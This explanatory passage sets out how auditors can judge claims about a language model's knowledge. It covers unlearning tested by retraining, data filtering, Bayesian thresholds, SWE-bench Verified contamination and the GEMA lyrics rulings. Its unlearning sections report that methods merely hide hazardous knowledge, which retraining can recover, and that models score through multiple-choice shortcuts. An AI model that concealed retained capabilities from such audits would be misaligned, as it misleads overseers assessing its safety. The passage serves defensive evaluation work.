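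This reasoning fails if the retraining facts imply the tested ones. Suppose the auditor retrains a model on "Quillan designed every lighthouse on the Marrowick coast" and then asks who designed the Marrowick lighthouse. A correct answer could come from the new sentence. To avoid this, Deeb and Roger removed overlapping questions from WMDP, a benchmark about hazardous knowledge, and split another benchmark by subject. They also used invented people with random birth years. A model that had never learned these birth years answered at most 31.2% of the held-back questions correctly after retraining. Guessing among four options gives 25%, and they had picked the best result from several training settings, so the retraining facts revealed little or nothing about the held-back answers.

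Researchers applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, with 157 questions in each group. They then retrained both the unlearned and original models in the same way. On facts from the original training, the unlearned model reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy. This ratio includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 80% and the unlearned model 70.4%, the ratio is 88%, but with chance accuracy at 25%, the unlearned model keeps only (70.4 − 25) / (80 − 25), or about 83%, of the accuracy above chance. Even so, the methods had hidden far more knowledge than they had removed.

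The birth years, which the model had learned through fine-tuning, gave a different result. For two of the three methods, the ratio was below 35%, which is about what guessing would produce if the original scored 75% or more. Invented facts are the easiest to keep independent, but if developers add them by fine-tuning, they may also be easier to remove than facts from the original training. An unlearning method that passes a test on such facts may fail on real ones. Deeb and Roger tried only one set of fine-tuned facts, so this needs further testing.

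The relearning test also has limited power. To check it, Deeb and Roger built a model known to contain hidden facts. They taught it birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide some of those years. Accuracy on the hidden birth years fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. The test might still fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, because recovering some facts would then not help recover the others.

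### Comparing with models that never learned the facts

Later work confirmed that a model's answers can't show whether unlearning has removed anything. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they trained both on Korean again, the formerly bilingual model improved much faster. A third model, trained from random parameters to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one. The bilingual model had evidently kept something in its parameters that no longer showed in its outputs. These experiments, and similar ones on arithmetic, tested skills in small models, not individual facts.

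Some newer methods seem to resist retraining better. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that accuracy on forgotten questions about images rose only from 29.3% to 30.6% after retraining on 20% of the forgotten data. This could mean that the method removed the information or that the retraining was too weak. After trying many learning rates and training lengths, Deeb and Roger recovered facts even from a model designed to resist fine-tuning.

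Filtering the training data avoids having to remove knowledge later, because the model never learns most of the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter looked for suspicious terms and removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. They compared the filtered models with models trained on the unfiltered data and then subjected to circuit breaking, which scrambles the activations for hazardous texts.

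Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breaking but didn't improve the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. General encyclopedia articles are unlikely to teach a model specialised virology, so the models with circuit breaking must have kept the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this training far longer than the others. Such texts can teach the tested facts directly, so a rising score doesn't prove that a model had kept them. Here the useful evidence is how fast the model learns them compared with one that never saw the material.

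A model can score well on multiple-choice questions without knowing the facts if the questions contain shortcuts. On the WMDP biology questions, always choosing the longest of the four answers gives 46% accuracy. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and also scored each answer separately without showing the options. Without the options, the filtered models performed at chance before any fine-tuning. Manipulating the models' activations to raise their scores worked surprisingly well when the options were shown but not when they weren't, which suggests that the models had learned to exploit the format.

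A model that doesn't know a fact can still use it if the fact is in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer, so filtering offers little protection if the model can search the web for the information. The results also come from fairly small models, trained on 550 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues caution that other attacks might recover more from the same models than theirs did.

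## Combining the evidence and setting the threshold

A positive test result makes a claim more probable. Whether it justifies the claim depends on the test's error rates, how plausible the claim was beforehand, how many other tests the auditor ran and how much harm a wrong conclusion would do.

### From a test result to a probability

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports a claim. For a positive result, it is the test's power divided by its false positive rate. If a test for training exposure has 60% power and a 1% false positive rate, a positive result is 60 times as likely for a text in the training data as for one outside it.

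The auditor also needs a prior, which is the probability of the claim before the test. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

If 5% of comparable texts were in the training data, the odds before the test are 5 to 95, or 0.053. A positive result raises them to 3.16, which is a probability of 3.16 / 4.16, or 76%. The table uses the same 5% prior.

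| Power | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a positive result | Probability after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1% | 600 | 97% | 2.1% |
| 60% | 1% | 60 | 76% | 2.1% |
| 60% | 10% | 6 | 24% | 2.3% |
| 4% | 1% | 4 | 17% | 4.9% |

The last row is like a test for a text that occurs only once in the training data. The test has a low false positive rate, but it detects so few of these texts that neither a positive nor a negative result changes the probability much.

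Auditors rarely know the prior for a closed model. They can estimate it from how often similar texts occur in open corpora, or report the likelihood ratio and the prior a reader would need to accept the claim. With a ratio of 60, a reader who wants to be 95% sure needs a prior of at least 24%.

The false positive rate can be uncertain too, and doubts about the controls can matter more than a very small p-value. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the controls are a poor match and the real rate is 30% instead of 1%. The average rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30%, or 3.9%. The likelihood ratio falls from 60 to about 15, and a positive result raises the probability from 5% to only 45%.

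The auditor must also define what counts as not having seen the text. Zhang and colleagues imagine a developer who has collected the text and tosses a coin to decide whether to remove it before training, leaving everything else unchanged. By this definition, a positive result caused only by incidental exposure to copies elsewhere in the training data is a false positive. An auditor looking for any leak must instead compare the model with one that saw no copies at all.

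### Testing many texts

A test with a 1% false positive rate wrongly flags about ten of every 1,000 texts the model never saw. Twelve positive results among 1,000 texts of unknown origin are therefore weak evidence that the model saw any of them. If it had seen none, the test would still flag at least 12 about 30% of the time. It would be very unlikely to flag 25 by chance, provided the texts are unrelated. With 25 positive results, the auditor can claim that the model saw some of the texts, but not which ones, since about ten of the 25 may be false positives.

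The auditor needs a stricter rule to make claims about individual texts. The simplest is to divide the acceptable chance of making any false claim by the number of tests. For a 5% chance over 1,000 tests, the auditor can make a claim about a text only if its p-value is at most 0.00005, which requires at least 19,999 controls in a conformal test.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of claims that are false. With 1,000 texts and a limit of 10%, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with a cutoff of 0.0001, the next with 0.0002, and so on. The auditor then finds the last p-value at or below its cutoff and claims exposure for that text and all those before it. If this is the thirtieth, with a cutoff of 0.003, the auditor makes 30 claims and should expect at most about three to be false. The 10% limit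 holds if the p-values are independent or tend to rise and fall together.

Reporting only the best result from many prompts on a single text is also multiple testing. If 20 independent prompts each have a 1% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 18%.

### Combining tests that overlap

Many membership tests, including plain loss and Min-K% Prob, use the same output probabilities, so a text full of stock phrases can mislead both of these tests. Multiplying their likelihood ratios is wrong unless they make their errors independently. For example, if each has a likelihood ratio of 60, multiplying gives 3,600, which would raise a prior of 5% to 99.5%.

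Suppose that when the loss test correctly flags a text, Min-K% Prob also flags it 90% of the time, and when the loss test wrongly flags one, Min-K% Prob also flags it 80% of the time. The second result then multiplies the ratio by only 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125, which brings it to 67.5 and raises the probability from 76% to 78%. The auditor can measure this overlap by running both tests on the same known members and controls and counting how often they agree.

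If the publisher draws each planted canary separately and the model saw neither of two canaries, the chance that both rank in the top thousandth of their sets is one in a million. The tests can still fail together, because a developer who filters out the web page containing both canaries removes them both.

### A threshold for each claim

The table proposes a minimum standard for each of the five claims in published research. These thresholds are judgements, not established rules.

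| Claim | Least evidence | Rival explanations to exclude | Wording the evidence permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training exposure | A match in the training data. For a closed model, a result that unseen matched controls or undrawn canaries reach at most once in 1,000 times | Web search, hints in the prompt, inference, poorly matched controls | "The training data contained this text or a close copy" |
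| Verbatim memorisation | A suffix of about 50 tokens that passes a comparison with matched controls at a false positive rate of 0.1% | Predictable or repetitive wording, boilerplate, text copied from the prompt | "The model memorised this passage or a close variant" |
| Reliable answers | Correct answers in 29 out of 29 wordings, on a test that at most 1% of comparable unknowable facts pass | Guesses, common answers, clues in names or options, web search | "The model gives this fact in at least 90% of wordings like these" |
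| Decodable information | Higher accuracy on new entities than a text-only classifier and an untrained copy, with 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero | Facts learned from the probe's labels, wording, plausibility, choice of the best layer | "A probe can read this kind of fact from the activations at this layer" |
| Use | Decodable information, and a change to it that alters the answers as predicted and clearly more than random changes of the same size | General damage, pathways the model doesn't normally use, effects on refusals only | "Changing this information changes the model's answers about this kind of fact" |

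For training exposure, a false positive rate of 1% is too high. With a prior of 5% and 60% power, about one in four claims of exposure would be wrong, compared with 3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Tests of a single text usually can't meet this stricter standard if the model is closed and hasn't memorised the text. The auditor should then report that the test was inconclusive.

Memorisation tests need an equally low false positive rate because models memorise few of the texts they see. In Cooper and colleagues' Wikipedia test, about 2.7% of the texts in the training data passed at a rate of 0.1%, so at most about 4% of these passes would be false. At a rate of 1%, false positives could make up a much larger share.

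A false positive rate of 1% is enough for reliable answers if the model knows many facts of the same kind. With a prior of 30% and 60% power, a pass raises the probability that the model knows the fact to 96%. The number of wordings also matters, because a model that answers correctly only 55% of the time has a 5% chance of getting five out of five wordings right. If all 29 answers to 29 wordings are correct, the auditor can rule out a success rate below 90% with 95% confidence, provided the wordings are a random sample of those that matter. Control facts are still necessary because a model may repeat one lucky guess 29 times.

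A probe's result for a single statement is weak evidence. If the probe is right 85% of the time for both true and false statements, a classification of "true" has a likelihood ratio of only 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7. The table therefore allows claims only about kinds of fact. A 95% interval is strict enough here because hidden cues in the text are a greater danger than chance. To claim that the model is hiding the information, the auditor must also show that the probe beats the model's own logit margin.

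A claim about use needs an experiment that changes the activations, and random changes of the same size are the most important control.

### Adjusting for the cost of error

If acting on a false claim does harm F and missing a true one does harm M, it makes sense to act on a claim when its probability exceeds F / (F + M). In research, a false claim can mislead later work, while a true claim that was missed can still be found with a better test. If acting on a false claim is 19 times as harmful as missing a true one, the threshold is 95%.

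In a safety audit, missing hazardous knowledge may be worse than a false alarm. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%. A positive result that raises the probability to 24% would then justify further tests or restrictions on the model, but not a published claim that the model has the knowledge.

Declaring a model safe because it no longer knows a fact is harder than showing that it does. Suppose there is a 50% prior probability that the model still knows the fact. If the test has 60% power and a 1% false positive rate, a negative result lowers that probability to only 29%. Lowering it to 10% would take at least 89% power at the same false positive rate, so any conclusion that a model lacks the knowledge should state the test's detection limit.

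In court, the threshold depends on the law. American civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so a probability of 76% could be enough. German civil courts must be convinced that the claim is true, and the code of procedure sets no numerical threshold. Because the parties will probably disagree about the prior, an expert should report the likelihood ratio and the resulting probability for several priors. The expert also needs to know how many texts and prompts the claimant tried, since claimants naturally present their best examples.

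### The SWE-bench Verified audit

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the code as it was before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. One reason, given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), was that all the frontier models OpenAI tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training.

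OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the hidden tests and the original human fix, and 15 turns to find a prompt that made the model reveal details. One judge model rated how much new information the answers contained, and another checked whether GPT-5 had revealed too much in the strongest cases. OpenAI published one example for each model.

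| Model | Supplied in the prompt | Reproduced by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | The task's ID | The problem in similar words, and the fix with the correct file and line numbers |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The ID and a summary of the change | A comment and four lines of code that the fix deleted |
| GPT-5.2 | The ID and part of the description | The correct new condition, but in the wrong place |

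The Gemini example is strong evidence of training exposure, because a model that had not been trained on the fix could hardly infer it from an ID. But the ID includes the number of the proposed change on GitHub, so Gemini may have learned the fix from GitHub rather than from the benchmark.

Claude's example is good evidence that it memorised code from Astropy, an astronomy library. But this is the code that the fix removed, and anyone attempting the task can see it, so the example doesn't show that Claude had seen the solution.

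The GPT-5.2 example is the weakest. The prompt mentioned that the program shouldn't query the database "when username is None", and the model proposed stopping if the username or password is missing. A good programmer could infer most of that from the prompt. OpenAI calls the answer the exact fix, but GPT-5.2 put the check before the code that looks for the username elsewhere, which would break some logins.

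OpenAI gives no false positive rate for the audit. GPT-5 could collect up to 22,500 answers across 500 tasks, three models and 15 turns, and OpenAI doesn't report how many cases were strong. OpenAI also ran the procedure on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and found rarer and milder cases, with no complete fix reproduced word for word. This comparison is informal, and the fixes in SWE-bench Pro may be harder to recite. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark are broken. A better control would be to run the same procedure on new fixes from the same projects as the original tasks, made after the models' training cutoffs.

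OpenAI also claims that higher scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. Its best evidence is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the hidden tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1 or 4.2. This suggests that knowledge from training helped, although that knowledge could have come from Django's release notes rather than the benchmark.

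The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. But OpenAI doesn't show that exposure explains all 31 successes or that earlier models failed these tasks. The evidence supports the claim that some models had seen some of the fixes or closely related material, but it doesn't establish how much this raised their scores. OpenAI also dropped the benchmark because it found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed, and this reason doesn't depend on contamination.

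### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. In November 2025, Munich Regional Court I ruled largely in GEMA's favour, finding that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics and that this counted as copying under German law (*Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025).

Both sides agreed that the lyrics were in the training data, so the court only had to decide whether the models had memorised them. GEMA's lawyers had asked simple questions such as "What are the lyrics of [song title]?" and then requested the chorus or a verse. They had switched off web search in the custom chatbots they used, and the questions didn't contain the lyrics. The court compared the answers with the originals and found the songs clearly recognisable. It decided that the lyrics were too long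 and complex to be reproduced by coincidence, but it didn't calculate a probability or test control songs.

OpenAI objected that GEMA had provoked the answers by trying prompts repeatedly and telling the custom chatbots that they were experts who knew all song lyrics. To show that users can steer a model, OpenAI presented a riddle of 13 small tasks whose answers formed lines from two of the songs. The court replied that GEMA's simple questions were nothing like the riddle.

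Repeated attempts give a model more chances to match a text by luck, but this matters little for long exact matches. If a model predicted each token of an unseen song independently with 58% accuracy, OLMo 2 32B's rate on unseen Wikipedia text, it would get 50 in a row right about once in 670 billion attempts. The real chance is higher because easily predicted tokens tend to occur together, but a few thousand attempts would still be unlikely to produce a match unless the lyrics were very repetitive.

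The argument is weaker for short or altered passages. OpenAI pointed out that nearly all the answers differed from the originals and that those for "36 Grad" and "Männer" were only fragments. GEMA could have answered both objections by asking the same chatbots for the lyrics of songs released after the training cutoff and measuring how much they got right. By the standard in the table, the evidence supports the claim that the models memorised recognisable parts of the lyrics, but not GEMA's claim that they memorised every song completely.

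The ruling is less useful for cases where the developer denies using a text. LG München I accepted that researchers can detect memorisation in such cases from how certain the model is of its output, but a court would need matched controls to interpret that certainty.

Controls would also have helped in a similar case against Suno, a music generator. The same chamber decided that case mostly in GEMA's favour on 31 July 2026. According to DATEV's *Urteil-GEMA-gegen-SUNO*, GEMA's prompts contained the original lyrics, the title and the musical style, but nothing about the melody or harmony. Suno argued that such prompts narrow the range of possible results. GEMA could have tested this by entering equally detailed prompts for songs that Suno's model had never processed and checking how closely the melodies matched.

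OpenAI has appealed against the lyrics ruling. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that the court misunderstood how models work and that models don't store retrievable copies of their training data. *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a law firm's case summary, lists the appeal as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Rhein-Zeitung's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* reports that there was still no final decision on 31 July 2026.
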